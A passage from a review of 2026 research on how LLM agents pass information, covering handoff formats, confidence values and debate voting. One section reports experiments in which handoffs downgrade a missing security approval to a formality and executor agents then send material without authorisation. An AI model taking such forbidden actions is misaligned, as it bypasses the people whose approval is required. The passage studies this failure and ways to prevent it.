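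Re-grounding the stage after the loss worked better than re-grounding the stage before it for all seven models on both collections. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, re-grounding every stage recovered 25.0 points, and re-grounding only the solver recovered 23.5. Re-grounding only the stage that wrote the list lowered the score by 2.5 points compared with no repair. Re-grounding only the list-writing stage lowered scores for all seven models on MATH-500, by 0.5 to 7 points, and for three on GSM-Hard.

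The stage that wrote the list already had a full restatement of the problem, so the original gave it little new information. Its instruction also still asked for a condensed list, so the solver received the same kind of message as before. In Liu's puzzle worlds, by contrast, giving note writers the full record helped a great deal because they had never seen most of the evidence. A builder therefore has to know whether the sender lacks the information or has it and leaves it out. If the sender leaves it out, the builder can change the sender's instruction or show the original to the receiver.

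Bu and colleagues also tried to predict, from the prompts alone, which stages would lose accuracy after a condensed message. Their rule was that a stage loses accuracy if it may output only expressions, but not if it is free to reason. They wrote down their predictions before running a new chain on GSM-Hard that contained both kinds of stage, each receiving the same kind of condensed list. The table shows how many points each model gained when they re-grounded one stage alone.

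| Model | Stage limited to expressions | Stage free to reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 27.0 |
| gemma-3-12B | 9.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 24.5 |
| phi-4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The rule predicted gains in the left column and none in the right, but the results were closer to the reverse. The stage that was free to reason also solved the problem, so it may have needed the missing conditions most. In a separate comparison, limiting a stage to expressions increased the whole chain's loss for 10 of 11 models on each collection, but that total doesn't show which stage needs the repair. In a second new chain, every message was supposed to contain enough for the next stage, yet three of the four models still lost between 6 and 10.5 points. Reading the prompts is evidently not enough to find the weak handoff, so a builder has to re-ground one stage at a time and compare the scores.

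The results so far are all from mathematics. On a word task called LastLetter, two models lost less than on MATH-500 in all four comparisons. With a condensed list, for example, Qwen2.5-7B lost 7.5 points on LastLetter and 27.0 on MATH-500. A newer model, gemma-4-12B, still lost 37.0 points on MATH-500 in the main chain.

### Taking over an interrupted programming job

An agent that takes over a programming job can usually reread the request and the code, so it doesn't have to rely on the handoff note alone. KC and Budathoki (2026) tested how much the note's format matters in that situation in *Handoff Debt*. They had the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B begin 75 jobs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. They interrupted it after its first edit, after its first test result and, where there was one, after its first edit following a failed test. This produced 181 interrupted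 jobs.

A second agent then continued from the frozen code. It always had the original request, and in three of the four conditions it also had one record from its predecessor, either the complete log, a free-form summary or a structured note. A program filled in some of the structured note's fields from the log, such as the files changed and the latest test result. A model wrote the other fields in free text, under headings that included "remaining uncertainty" and "recommended next action". The note could therefore hold far more information than a schema with only a status and a confidence value.

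| What the second agent received | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 4 31B | Devstral Small 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code only | 46.4% | 42.5% | 34.3% |
| Code and structured note | 50.8% | 43.6% | 44.8% |
| Code and free-form summary | 51.4% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Code and complete log | 52.5% | 49.2% | 49.2% |

These are the shares of jobs that passed the benchmark's tests at the end. The two kinds of note differ by one job out of 181 for Qwen, one for Gemma and two for Devstral, which is no evidence that either is better. The log did best for all three models, and only the log beat code alone by a statistically significant margin for each. The notes did so only for Devstral.

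The overall rates combine two different kinds of job. In 61 of the 181 jobs, the first agent had already fixed the bug before the interruption, and the second agent only had to leave the fix intact. In the 110 jobs that were simply unfinished, Gemma solved 17.3% from the code alone, 15.5% with a summary, 16.4% with a structured note and 23.6% with the log. Qwen solved one more of these unfinished jobs with the summary than with the log.

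Notes saved work even when they didn't change the result. With only the code, Qwen typically needed 99 steps, counting its own actions and the replies from its tools. It needed 53 with a summary, 55 with a structured note and 41 with the log. With the log, the opening prompt was 87,000 characters, about nine times as long as with either note, and on longer jobs the log would eventually become too long to pass on.

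Individual jobs show how a structured note can help or hurt. In one, only the agent with the structured note succeeded. The note identified the bug and the relevant test, and recorded doubt about the predecessor's partial fix. In another, the structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the agent that received it failed, while the agents given the summary or the log succeeded. In a third, only the agent with the log succeeded. KC and Budathoki ran each job once per condition in the main study, so some of these differences may be luck.

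Their prompt told each receiving agent to treat the notes as history and to check important claims against the code. An agent that follows this advice can recover from a poor note by rerunning a test. Many receivers in other setups have nothing comparable to check, which may be why format mattered so much less here than in Bu and colleagues' chains.

### The same message in prose, labelled text and JSON

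Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, compared three formats for messages within a team of agents. Free-form messages were ordinary prose. Semi-structured messages had labelled slots, such as status, evidence and confidence, which the agents filled in with words. Structured messages were JSON, with entries such as status and confidence limited to fixed options. In their published example, an agent reports that two film directors were both American, and all three versions include the evidence.

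The teams ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, with its thinking mode switched off. They answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia pages and solved programming problems. Bai and Shi then used two automatic methods, MAS-GEPA and MAS-MIPRO, to rewrite the agents' instructions and keep the versions that scored better on practice questions. The table shows scores averaged over both kinds of task and four ways of organising the team.

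| Instructions | Free-form | Semi-structured | JSON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 21.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Rewritten by MAS-GEPA | 22.8 | 21.0 | 22.1 |
| Rewritten by MAS-MIPRO | 21.3 | 23.4 | 24.1 |

With the original instructions, prose scored about three points higher than JSON. One method of revising the instructions nearly closed the gap, and the other put JSON ahead. A builder who switches to JSON without revising the instructions may therefore blame the format for a problem that better instructions would solve.

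It is also unclear how much of the original gap arose at the handoffs. In one of the four team designs, the agents worked separately and took a majority vote, so no agent read another's message. Free-form answers still scored higher than JSON on the Wikipedia questions, 28 to 22. That difference must have come from how the format affected each agent's own answer, or from chance. Without that design, the averages for the original instructions are 20.8, 18.8 and 18.2. This gap is slightly smaller, and the format's effect on each agent's own answer could account for part of it.

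### Copying facts down a chain

A form may have more of an advantage when a message is passed on many times. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) wrote short work briefs that each contained twelve facts, such as who owned a task, when it was due and what nobody was allowed to do. A model rewrote each brief six times in a row, each time working only from the previous message. Every rewrite had to contain the complete brief. Zeng tried several formats, including free prose, prose with an added instruction to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, and JSON with six fixed fields, two of which were called "constraints" and "prohibitions".

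With a capable model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, the format hardly mattered, and every format kept at least 97.3% of the facts through six rewrites. Prose with the added instruction kept all the facts and used 26% fewer tokens than JSON. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked only for "the important parts" in their chains, which lost most of the details, so the instruction probably accounts for much of the difference.

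A very small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, lost more facts when it first turned the brief into JSON than when it wrote carefully instructed prose, but it lost fewer in later steps. After the first step, 80.0% of the facts survived in JSON, compared with 96.2% in the instructed prose. Over the next five steps, JSON lost another 4.7 points, while the instructed prose lost 14.5 and free prose 21.8. The instructed prose was still ahead at the end, by about 82% to 75%. Zeng suggests that a fixed field makes each fact easier to copy by giving it a stable place. Simple lines of names and values did not have this advantage, so not every kind of structure provides it.

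Giving a fact a stable place also preserves mistakes. When Zeng replaced an owner's name with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chains, the final JSON message still contained the wrong name 97% of the time. Nothing else in the brief contradicted the wrong name, so no format could have corrected it.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested whether requirements also survive deliberate shortening, using Qwen3-8B on 48 invented business requests. One agent read the request and wrote a handoff, and other agents then chose settings that were supposed to satisfy two mandatory requirements. The final choice broke at least one requirement in 62.5% of cases with a free-text handoff and in 56.2% with a JSON handoff that gave each requirement its own entry.

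Another model then shortened the handoff to at most 120 words. Violations rose to 75.0% with free text but stayed at 56.2% with JSON. The rise amounts to six requests out of 48, and Chen and colleagues did not test the difference between the two formats statistically, so this is weak evidence that separate entries protect requirements. Even with unshortened JSON, the agents broke a requirement in more than half of the requests, so giving a requirement its own entry does not ensure that agents follow it.

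### A blocker that no longer blocks

A handoff can also mention a requirement but weaken it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, give the example of a company that wants to send out a redacted summary before a deadline. A reviewing agent points out that sharing it outside the company requires a security review and that the approval is missing. The handoff then describes the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The executor, the agent that has to act, acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

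This handoff mentions the missing approval, so a test that checked only for that mention would pass it. Sun and colleagues therefore measured separately whether the handoff deactivated the blocker and whether the executor then chose a forbidden action. They counted a blocker as deactivated if the handoff turned it into a caveat, deferred it or dropped what the executor needed to act on it. The executor could see the handoff and the goal but not the full policy. In all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, the reviewing agent had identified the blocker correctly.

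| What happened to the blocker in the handoff | Deactivated | Forbidden action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carried forward directly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shortened over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Shortened with the schema preserved | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| Absorbed into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Approval left to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |

Most of the conditions pushed the writer towards weakening blockers, for instance by putting a plan or deadline ahead of the blocker, so these results don't show how often agents do this in ordinary work. A separate series of summaries gives a better idea. A light summary deactivated 25.0% of the blockers and led to no forbidden actions. An ordinary handoff with two simulated steps deactivated all of them, and the executor chose a forbidden action in 54.2% of cases. Only the longer chains in that series added talk of a consensus to deliver.

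Sun and colleagues next tried to repair the damaged handoffs. They describe a blocker with four fields: a stop label, the unmet prerequisite, the authority that can resolve it, and a fallback allowed in the meantime. They ran each of 64 damaged handoffs through the executor twice. The executor chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time without a repair, and never when all four fields were restored. It recognised the blocker in 6.2% of cases without the repair and 99.2% with it.

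In a separate panel, with newly written handoffs, they restored one field at a time.

| What they restored | Forbidden action |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| Prerequisite only | 73.4% |
| Authority only | 21.9% |
| Fallback only | 10.9% |
| Stop label only | 0.0% |
| All four fields | 0.0% |

Stating that the action must stop had a far larger effect than stating that an approval was missing, which made little difference. But the executor's instructions partly caused this result. They told it to choose a safe fallback if the handoff contained an explicit blocker or a duty to check approval, and to treat caveats as non-blocking. An executor following these instructions would stop if it saw a stop label, but without one it might treat "approval is missing" as a caveat and carry on. The gap between 0.0% and 73.4% therefore partly measures how well the models followed those instructions.

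The rule is plausible because ordinary software behaves much the same way. A program that merges every change marked "pass" will ignore a worrying remark in a free-text field. A language model can be more careful if a builder asks it to be. When Sun and colleagues gave the executor the same 64 damaged handoffs but told it to check for visible authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%. The handoffs were still damaged, so a later agent without that instruction could make the original mistake.

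Models differed widely in how often they chose a forbidden action. Averaged over all main conditions, including those with an intact blocker, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in thinking mode did so in 58.3% of runs. GPT-5.4 mini never did, although 22.7% of its blockers were deactivated. The tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short menu of actions. In a real office, an executor could have asked someone.

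### Why a list can fail where a label works

Bu and colleagues' condensed list did much worse than prose, yet a single label was enough to stop Sun and colleagues' executor. The results differ partly because the receivers needed different amounts of information. The executor needed one yes-or-no fact to decide whether to send the summary, and the label supplied it. A model solving a maths problem needs every condition and the relationships between them, but a list of quantities doesn't record how they fit together. Chu and Shen's reporting loss measures this same dependence on the question the receiver has to answer.

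A stop label is also less complete than the 0.0% score suggests. To succeed, the executor only had to avoid sending the summary. To obtain the approval, it would have needed to know which approval was missing and who could grant it. In the replayed handoffs, leaving out the authority led to no forbidden actions, even though the next agent might not have known whom to ask.

A list of blockers can also leave out how they relate to each other. Suppose a handoff lists "approval missing", "summary redacted" and "deadline Friday". All three may be true, but the reader can't tell from them that approval must come before sending, or whether redacting the summary removes the need for approval. One of Sun and colleagues' handoffs wrongly presented redaction as sufficient preparation for sharing. Bu and colleagues' relationships clause might help in such a case, but they tested it only on mathematics.

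The evidence that a typed field protects a warning better than a sentence does is weaker than the repair figures suggest. All of Sun and colleagues' handoffs, including the ones that failed, had both status fields and text. Their repairs added a plain statement and updated the matching status field, so a clear sentence such as "do not send this" might have worked just as well on its own. Shortening the handoffs with the schema preserved did far less harm than the other kind of shortening, which fits the results from Zeng's and Chen and colleagues' JSON messages, but Sun and colleagues' two methods differed in more than one way. A cleaner test would send the same blocker once as a firm sentence and once as a field, to an executor with no rule about which of them counts.

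## Experiments on confidence values attached to a result

Developers who worry about losing an agent's hedges often add a confidence field to the schema. Instead of writing "probably a billing problem", the agent sends the label "billing" with the number 0.7. A program can act on that number, but the number can replace the hedge only if it tracks how often the agent is right and the receiver uses it. Even then, it may leave out why the agent was unsure.

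### Scoring a confidence value

Researchers measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands of similar confidence, find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. The agent in the earlier example answers ten questions and gets seven right. If it gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, there is one band with no gap, so the error is zero. If it gives 0.9 to the seven right answers and 0.6 to the three wrong ones, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.6, and the error is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25.

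The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. When every answer has 0.7, every pair ties and AUROC is 0.5, no better than random numbers. The agent that gives right answers 0.9 and wrong ones 0.6 scores a perfect 1. If one of its three wrong answers had also received 0.9, that answer would tie with all seven right ones, and AUROC would fall to (14 + 3.5) / 21 = 0.83.

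An orchestrator, the program or model that assigns work to the agents, can usually recheck only some answers, so it needs discrimination more than calibration. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. If answers marked 0.6 have always been wrong, the orchestrator can relabel that value as zero, but relabelling can't separate right answers from wrong ones if they all have the same 0.7.

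### Where the number comes from

*LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compared ways of getting a confidence value from eleven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models sorted texts, such as customers' banking requests, into 3 to 151 categories.

Some methods use only what the model writes. The model can state a percentage, choose one of five levels from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", or answer ten times so that a program can count how often the most common label appears. Other methods use the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of each permitted label, the same kind of probabilities that constrained decoding rescales. The table shows averages over nine of the models, excluding two small Llama models.

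| Source of the confidence value | AUROC | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten repeated answers | 0.569 | 0.254 |
| Percentage stated before the label | 0.618 | 0.217 |
| Percentage stated after the label | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| Five-step scale, stated after the label | 0.636 | 0.150 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is right | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| Token probabilities of the whole label | 0.764 | 0.223 |
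| Token probabilities, averaged where labels diverge | 0.754 | 0.185 |

The models were right about 72% of the time with every method in the table, so the methods differ in how well they identify errors. Across all the variants tested, token-probability methods had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for methods that use only the output.

The five-step scale is the best calibrated, but it separates correct answers from wrong ones less well than a stated percentage does, most likely because five steps produce many ties. A builder who chose a method by calibration error alone would therefore pick a poor one for routing doubtful cases. Confidence values based on repeated answers are barely better than treating every answer as certain, which gives a calibration error of 0.276. The models must therefore have repeated the same label nearly every time.

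Field order matters here too, since the stated percentage discriminated better when it came after the label.

Some models did much better than average. With token probabilities, Qwen 3.5 9B reached an AUROC of 0.793 and a calibration error of 0.053. Gemma 4 31B was right more often than Qwen (80% against 75%), but its five-step ratings only reached an AUROC of 0.673. Cook and Song used one prompt per method, did not let the models reason before answering, and tested no closed general-purpose model. Builders whose vendor hides token probabilities can use only the weaker methods.

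### Training agents to send and use confidence

A good number is useful at a handoff only if the receiver acts on it. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained both sides in a system they call MASCAL. All its agents start from the same open-weight model, Qwen3-8B. The sender answers its part of the task, writes a short analysis of how reliable that answer is, and then produces a number. The software takes this number from the model's scores for two tokens that stand for high and low confidence:

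c = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_H − z_L)))

Here z_H and z_L are the two scores, so equal scores give a confidence of 0.5. Training rewards right answers and penalises the gap between the confidence and the outcome. The receiver then trains on the sender's actual reports. For each token the receiver writes, the software measures how much the token's probability changes when the confidence value is masked. It gives more weight in training to the tokens whose probabilities change most.

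Fan and colleagues tested four arrangements. In two, the agents searched for facts and the receiver worked from either one report or two. In the other two, the receiver reviewed a finished answer to a logic or maths problem. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

| Team | One report | Two reports | Logic review | Maths review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained without confidence values | 47.5 | 54.8 | 73.9 | 72.9 |
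| MASCAL | 59.0 | 61.5 | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| MASCAL with the value hidden | 50.0 | 55.0 | 76.3 | 77.4 |
| MASCAL with a random value | 49.3 | 54.8 | 73.9 | 73.1 |
| Variant that writes the value as text | 50.0 | 56.3 | 73.9 | 77.4 |

Hiding the confidence value lowered the score by 9 points when the receiver depended on one report, but hardly lowered it when the receiver could review the solution itself. In the reviews, random values did more harm than hidden ones because they misled a receiver that could otherwise have judged the content. Some of the 9-point drop probably came from confusion, since the receiver had learned to expect a number, but the comparison with the team trained without confidence values also suggests that the values provide a large benefit.

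An ordinary JSON confidence field resembles the last row, because the model writes the number as text. With one report, that variant scored only 2.5 points higher than the team without confidence, and on the logic problems the sender's stated values had an AUROC of 0.50. A builder with access to the model's scores could keep the same schema and have a program calculate the number instead. Confidence values can also lower accuracy if they are badly trained. Without the part of the training that directly corrects the receiver's own probabilities, accuracy with two reports fell to 51.8%, below that of the team that sent no confidence.

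In the search tasks, the receiver searched more when the sender's confidence was low. The final answers in which the system was most confident, the top fifth, were right 86% to 97% of the time, depending on the task. Low confidence was a sign that an answer needed work, but another search seldom fixed it. When Fan and colleagues sent the least confident fifth of the one-report answers back for another round, overall accuracy rose by only 0.74 points. Rechecking a random fifth lowered it by 0.17 points.

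MASCAL also helped in longer chains it had not trained on. Accuracy was 37.9% against 32.4% on questions with three linked steps, and 20.2% against 17.2% with four. But the training needs a right answer to check each confidence value against, so the method doesn't carry over directly to questions that have no settled answer.

The receiver gets the sender's answer, supporting rationale and confidence value, but not the sender's written analysis of its own reliability. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a sentence from that analysis would have worked as well as the confidence value, or whether sending both would have worked better.

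### Combining two agents' values

If two agents each answer the same question with a confidence of 0.8, the system needs one value for its result. Multiplying the odds, as in the example of the three sensors, gives 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 0.94. This result is right only if the agents' evidence is independent. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) tested this rule on pairs of open-weight models that answered separately, exchanged their reasoning once and answered again.

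Their main method works in two stages. Each agent keeps its first answer unless the exchange has raised its confidence by more than a set amount. The system then combines the two surviving values. To correct for overlap between the agents, it multiplies the combined log-odds by a discount w:

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−w(L_1 + L_2)))

L_1 and L_2 are the logarithms of the two agents' odds, and the formula applies when the agents agree on the answer. Elahi and colleagues fitted w on questions with known answers. It was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65, so two agents' agreement usually provided about two thirds of the evidence it would if they were independent. With w at 0.65, the two values of 0.8 combine to 0.86 instead of 0.94.

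For the main method, the discount reduced calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 with token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated confidence. It left the ranking of answers almost unchanged, as expected, because the same rule shrinks every combined value. The combined values ranked answers better than the confidence of the agent that had done best on the practice questions.

Fitting one discount per pair of agents is a crude correction, because the discount is the same whether the two agents read the same web page or found separate sources. It will be too large for some questions and too small for others. Chu and Shen could divide out the shared inspection report exactly, because they knew what it contained.

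The combined value can also hide a disagreement. When the agents give different answers, the method picks the more confident one and divides its odds by the other's. If one agent answers yes with 0.9 and the other answers no with 0.8, the odds are 9 / 4 = 2.25 to 1, and the system reports "yes" with 0.69 before any discount. Two agents that both answered yes with 0.6 would also produce 0.69, because 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A receiver with only the label and the number can't tell whether the agents agreed.

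### Calibrated stages in an uncalibrated pipeline

In many pipelines the agents do different parts of a job, and the result is right only if every part is. Suppose two agents each get their part right on 80 of 100 jobs and always report a confidence of 0.8. Both are perfectly calibrated, but how often the final result is right still depends on whether they fail on the same jobs.

| How the errors fall | Both stages right | One stage wrong | Both stages wrong |
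| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| On the same jobs | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Never on the same job | 60 | 40 | 0 |

Multiplying the two reports gives 0.64, which is correct only in the first row. Passing on the last stage's 0.8 is correct only in the second. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make the same point with coin tosses and give the general formula for two stages:

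P(both right) = p_1 p_2 + ρ √(p_1(1 − p_1)) √(p_2(1 − p_2))

Here p_1 and p_2 are the two success rates, and ρ is the correlation between the stages' successes. In the example, the formula gives 0.64 + 0.16ρ, which is 0.80 when ρ is 1 and 0.60 when ρ is −0.25.

Errors in real pipelines probably coincide more often than chance would predict, since a badly scanned document can mislead both the agent that extracts the figures and the one that interprets them. Lin and colleagues found such a link between errors for both models they tested on simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. On chained questions they found only a weak link, in one of four conditions. When errors coincide in a chain, multiplying the stages' confidence values gives too low a result. Overlap had the opposite effect in Elahi and colleagues' debates, where the second agent served as confirmation and the combined value came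 out too high. So if a pipeline's multiplied confidence far exceeds its success rate, coinciding errors alone can't be the cause, and the builder should check whether the stages' own values are inflated.

Asking the agent how likely the whole job is to succeed avoids the multiplication, but the answers may be inaccurate. Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 questions in at most six steps and estimate this probability at each step. At the first step the average estimate was about 49%, but 66% of the runs succeeded. Only two of the fifteen runs that reached the sixth step succeeded, but the average estimate at that step was about 45%. The estimates were too low early and much too high late, and averaging over all steps partly hides both errors. When the researchers repeated the test with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, a baseline that used only the step number still gave more accurate probabilities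 than the agent.

A separate program can estimate the probability of success from a record of the whole run. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, calculated up to 48 features of the token probabilities in a run, such as how they changed between steps, and fitted a simple statistical model to predict success. On short factual questions, the calibration error was 0.068, compared with 0.121 for the agent's stated confidence. On graduate-level science questions, the error was 0.102 compared with 0.454, and AUROC rose from 0.593 to 0.706.

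The most dramatic result was on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, where the calibration error fell from 0.656 to 0.031. But a program can achieve that just by learning that the agent nearly always fails and giving almost every run a low value. AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, so the program was not much better at identifying the few successes. The models in this study, which included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, are no longer current.

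### What a single number leaves out

Even with an accurate probability, the receiver can't tell whether to step in without knowing what a failure would do. Suppose one agent is about to open a file and another is about to send an email, and both report a confidence of 0.7. Opening the wrong file wastes a minute, but an email to the wrong person can't be recalled, so a five-minute check makes sense only for the email. Lin and colleagues therefore distinguish the risk of failure from the benefit of stepping in, which is the expected value of the outcome if the receiver intervenes minus the expected value if the work continues.

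The benefit also depends on why the agent is unsure and who can help. An ambiguous request and an incomplete search need different remedies. Asking a user who doesn't know the missing fact wastes time, and passing the case to a colleague makes sense only if the colleague is likely to do better, however unsure the first agent is.

A written explanation of doubt can include the reason for it. To support their argument about confidence laundering, Shi and colleagues compared a number with a written description of the doubt. They had Qwen-1.5B search the web and answer questions that required facts from several sources. It answered each question 20 times, and they counted it as uncertain if its answers had many different meanings. A second program then used one of four kinds of message to judge whether the model had been uncertain.

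| What the receiver got | AUROC | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the doubt | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and a signal from the model's hidden state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

This is the most direct evidence that a number can lose information that a sentence would have kept, but it comes from one very small model and one collection of questions. The accuracy figures may also overstate how well the weaker messages worked, so AUROC is the safer guide. About 79% of the questions counted as highly uncertain in a related analysis, and if the same cut-off applied here, a receiver that always guessed "uncertain" would have matched the accuracy achieved with the written description.

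The hidden state is the set of numbers a model computes internally as it writes. Shi and colleagues suggest converting some of it into a few extra inputs for the next model, or passing part of it on directly. Both methods require access to the sender's internals and a receiver that can use them, which rules out many teams built from different vendors' models. People can't read the signal, so Shi and colleagues recommend adding a readable summary wherever a human has to inspect the work.

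The gap between the original score's AUROC of 0.667 and the hidden signal's 0.874 shows mainly that the original score was poor. It doesn't prove that a number is too narrow a format. The receiver only had to rank answers by uncertainty, and that ranking is a set of numbers. A program on the sender's side could calculate the same numbers and put them in an ordinary confidence field, with the same AUROC. An experiment would have to make the receiver choose between actions, such as asking the user or searching again, to test whether the hidden state conveys more than any number could.

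### How much a hedge conveys

Replacing a hedge with a number can lose only the information the hedge contained. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether 13 models used phrases like "I think" and "it is likely" consistently across 11 collections of questions. When a model wrote a sentence containing "I think", they had it answer the same question several more times and measured the share of new answers that did not contradict the sentence. They averaged this share over all such sentences to find the level of confidence "I think" indicates for that model, regardless of what a human would take the phrase to mean.

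These averages were fairly stable within one collection. An average calculated from one set of questions differed from the confidence behind individual sentences in another set by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the two sets came from different collections, the difference was 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a phrase that signals one level of confidence in trivia answers may signal quite a different level in science answers.

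The models also barely distinguished one hedge from another. The correlation between collections in how they ranked hedging phrases was 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.86, so most of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors of any model, but partly because its phrases all stood for nearly the same confidence, which makes them easy to predict and not very informative.

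These tests used short answers with at most one hedge per sentence. They compared the hedges with how consistent the model's answers were, not with whether they were correct, so a model that gave the same wrong answer every time counted as confident.

Replacing "probably" with a number may therefore lose little information about how unsure the sender was. "Probably" alone can still be enough for some decisions, since in Kwon's access test it stopped Claude Sonnet 4.6 from approving any wrong request. A single field more easily loses the detail around the hedge. A buyer who reads "There are 400 units, but the count is from March, so someone should ring the warehouse" learns which claim is doubtful, why, and how to settle it, but a confidence of 0.7 beside the number 400 conveys none of this.

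## Experiments on disagreement among agents

When several agents answer the same question, the message that reports the result can omit a competing answer as well as any doubt about the reported one. Suppose three agents categorize a support ticket, and the system puts the category with the most votes into a field called "verdict". A 3–0 vote for "billing" produces the same message as a 2–1 vote, so the receiver can't tell whether anyone disagreed, or why.

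The cost depends on how often the outvoted agent is right, and on whether anyone could tell when it is.

### The accuracy in discarded votes

He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, measured this with three older models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models answered 1,754 questions on subjects such as maths, science and common sense. Each model first answered alone, then went through two rounds of debate in which it read the others' answers and could change its own. The majority of the final votes decided the system's answer.

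The final vote split 2–1 on 686 questions (39.1%), and the outvoted model was right in 175 of those splits (25.5%). Multiplying the two shares gives the accuracy that the discarded votes contained:

0.391 × 0.255 ≈ 0.10

Majority voting scored 74.3%. A perfect referee, who sided with the outvoted model exactly when it was right, would have scored 84.3%. A referee can therefore add at most ten percentage points, and real referees add much less. The table shows the results for four rules for handling split votes.

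| Rule for a 2–1 split | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the majority's answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always side with the outvoted model | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| Let GPT-4o read the debate and rule | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |

Minority Sentinel is a small statistical classifier, not a language model. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as who changed sides and how often the models endorsed each side's reasoning, to estimate the chance that the outvoted model is right. It overturns the vote only when that chance exceeds a threshold.

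Before the arguments are considered, the odds that the outvoted model is right are 175 to 511, or about 1 to 3. Overturning a vote improves accuracy only when the odds are better than even, so the arguments have to raise them about threefold. When GPT-4o overturned the majority, the outvoted model was right 43% of the time. This was better than the initial odds, so GPT-4o did pick up something useful. But it was still less than half, so its interventions lowered accuracy overall. The classifier was right in 81% of its interventions, which raised accuracy, but it made only 48 and left 136 of the majority's 175 mistakes uncorrected.

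He et al. attribute GPT-4o's failure to blind spots it shares with the debating models. That may be part of the reason, but He et al. also tuned the classifier's threshold for caution, whereas they only asked GPT-4o for rulings. A judge instructed to overturn only on strong evidence might have done better. GPT-4o also supplied eight of the classifier's 22 features, including ratings of the quality of each side's reasoning. Without those eight features, the gain was 1.43 points.

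The figure of 1.71 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each collection of questions based on the same questions they used to report results. The best single threshold across all the collections gave 1.08 points.

Most of the classifier's success came from the record of the debate. With only four facts about the votes, such as how many different answers the models gave at the start, it gained 0.51 points. A receiver can therefore use a vote count to see that an answer needs checking, but needs the arguments to check it well.

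### Comparing arguments where they diverge

The receiver may not need the whole debate. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAuditor, a system that looks only at where the agents' reasoning diverges.

The method first cuts each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean nearly the same thing. This produces a tree in which agents share a path until they disagree. At each branching point, a language model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the branch with better support. In a word problem about pizza, for example, one branch mixed up quantities for different sizes, and another wrongly added someone called Kate to the headcount. The model rejected both and reached the right answer, which only a minority of the agents had given.

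Yang and colleagues also trained this model on pairs of right and wrong branches, chosen so that a branch's popularity did not reveal which was right. The next table separates questions that the majority got right from those that only a minority got right. GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems and AMC contains competition problems.

| Who decides | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
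| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Language model as judge | 89.6% | 6.7% | 83.3% | 72.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% | 91.7% | 81.8% |

On GSM8K, the judge rejected about 10% of correct majority answers and chose about 7% of correct minority answers. AgentAuditor rejected about 3% of the correct majority answers and chose 65% of the correct minority ones. The judge chose correct minority answers far more often on AMC, so its low rate on GSM8K doesn't show that language models are unable to recognise a good dissenting argument.

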